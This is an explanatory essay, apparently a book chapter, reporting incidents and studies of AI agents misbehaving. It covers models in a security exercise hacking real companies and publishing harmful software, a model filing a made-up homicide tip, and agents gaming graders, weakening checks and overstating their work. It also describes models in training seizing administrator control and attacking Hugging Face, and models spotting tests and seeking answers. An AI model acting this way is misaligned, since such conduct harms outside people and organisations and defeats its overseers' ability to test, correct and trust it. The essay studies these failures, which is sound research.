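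Mythos 5 went furthest. It set out to create an account on a public software library, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to find money to pay for a phone number, and when that failed, it found a free way to register. It then published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and used what it gained from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from the company it had mistaken for its target and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real, but carried on in most reruns.

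Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious. Most of the models in those transcripts had no opportunity to do the same thing, so the search doesn't show how rare the behaviour is when models have the opportunity. The rate was far higher when AISI ran a similar exercise with internet access deliberately on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, about 21%.

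Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In another exercise, which AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model tried to get into the institute's testing systems from the open internet. It set off a security alert but caused no damage.

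The same pattern appears outside cybersecurity. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that worked honestly on standard tasks sometimes began to cheat on harder versions. When Qwen's developers blocked one way of finding answers online, their agents tried others. Models seem to use forbidden means mainly when they have no permitted ones left, much as the coffee robot's choice depends on how good its harmless options are.

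Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers actions that Claude models took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction, such as a fee for access to data, and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the practical effect minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the cyberattacks. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not say how many incidents it had found or in what share of runs, so we cannot work out a rate.

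In one of these cases, described in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was a Philadelphia police form for information about an unsolved homicide. The model made up a tip and submitted it, without having to work around anything. The objective did not mention that false answers on some forms could hurt a grieving family, probably because this was so obvious that nobody thought to say it.

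### Persistence, habit or power

People have offered three explanations for such behaviour. A model may simply keep working on its task after it should have stopped, it may have learned in training to game whatever measures its performance, or it may be seeking power.

Persistence fits Anthropic's incidents best. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight, and some of the models tried to stop. It described the fault as "recklessness", a willingness to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm, along with a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. Persistence also explains the police tip, since inventing a tip gives a model no power and doesn't obviously raise its score. It does not explain why OpenAI's second agent denied having removed the monitor, although a model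 can also misreport its work by mistake.

A habit of gaming scores better explains o3's behavior. METR's tests did not reward it for a high score, so its tendency to pursue one must have come from training. On one set of programming problems, models often wrote code to read the answers from a file that did not exist. This could not help them finish the task, but it makes sense as a habit learned from training tasks where the answers were sometimes available.

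Rogero also describes an experiment by Axel Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research. They taught versions of o3 different things about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward, then observed which the model followed when the two conflicted. It strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and increasingly so as training went on.

A very small fault in a reward can teach a language model an unintended habit. OpenAI once trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, using a reward that happened to score answers higher if they mentioned creatures such as goblins. The model learned to bring up goblins. OpenAI then used some of its answers to train later models, and those models kept mentioning goblins too. The habit harmed nobody, but the developers discovered it only after the models had learned it.

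If the trouble is a habit, developers should be able to change it, though not necessarily by punishing it. METR warns that punishing the cheating a monitor catches will also teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Developers can instead tell the model during training that gaming the score is allowed, a method Rogero calls more successful. The model is then not disobeying when it games the score, and it seems less likely to learn to disobey in general. Researchers do not understand well why this works, and the method has known gaps.

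The strongest evidence that models pursue power comes from OpenAI. In Rogero's account, models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the models' access, repaired the faults and continued the training. Within days the models found a new way to communicate, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. They were apparently trying to cheat on the tests OpenAI had set them.

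Control over a computer system is power by any ordinary definition, and these models coordinated to get and use it. But they seem to have sought it to improve their scores. Like the coffee robot, a model can seek power simply because it is persistent at its task, so it is misleading to treat persistence and power-seeking as rival explanations. "Benign" over-persistence is therefore close to what the argument from a narrow objective predicts, and "benign" describes the agent's motive better than its effects.

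The models in these incidents sought much less power than the AI in the paperclip story. Mythos 5 looked for enough money to pay for a phone number and stopped once it could register for free, rather than building up wealth in case it proved useful later. Several models did seek access, accounts or money when these would help with a task, which is some evidence for what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, but not for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. However, lasting control is of little use to a model in an exercise that ends within a day or two, and nobody has run the same test with an open-ended objective and ten years to pursue it.

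Greater capability does not clearly make the problem more common. AISI found no clear trend across developers and concluded that the details of training matter as well as capability. Of the studies that Rogero compares, one found that more capable models cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models, another found the same except among Claude models, and a third found that more capable models cheated less. The two newer models in Anthropic's replication did better than Mythos 5, and the company found some evidence that extra alignment training was the reason. But a more capable model can do more damage each time the problem occurs. An agent that attacks Hugging Face does more harm than one that circles a lagoon in a boat-racing game, though the two may have much the same fault.

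### Models that suspect a test

Almost all of this evidence comes from tests, and models increasingly recognise them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate a when it considers that it may be in a test, and at rate b when it does not. The rate that testers measure is then

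0.96a + 0.04b.

If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test (a = 0) but misbehaves a quarter of the time otherwise (b = 25%), the testers measure a misbehavior rate of only 1%. They might well approve a model that would misbehave in one in four real tasks.

Tests can also overestimate how much harm a model would do. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that treats a simulation as a game might do things there that it would never do to real people. If a were 30% and b were zero, the testers would measure about 29%, even though the model was harmless outside the test. METR raises a similar doubt about o3, which may have taken some tasks for puzzles that called for an unconventional solution.

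A model that recognises a test does not always behave better in it. In March 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published test it was taking and looked for the answers. Rogero counts two runs in which it succeeded and sixteen in which it failed.

Asking the model what it believes is of limited help. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written. Mythos 5 sometimes wrote that its next step would work whether or not its surroundings were real. When the researchers questioned it afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

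Records of ordinary use avoid part of this difficulty, because the users are doing real work rather than running a test. The research organisation Transluce searched transcripts of people working with coding agents for cases where the agent exaggerated what it had achieved or weakened the checks on its work. According to Rogero's summary, both kinds of misconduct were common, and in nearly 2% of the transcripts the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. At that rate, a programmer who started ten sessions a week would encounter such a case about once every five weeks.
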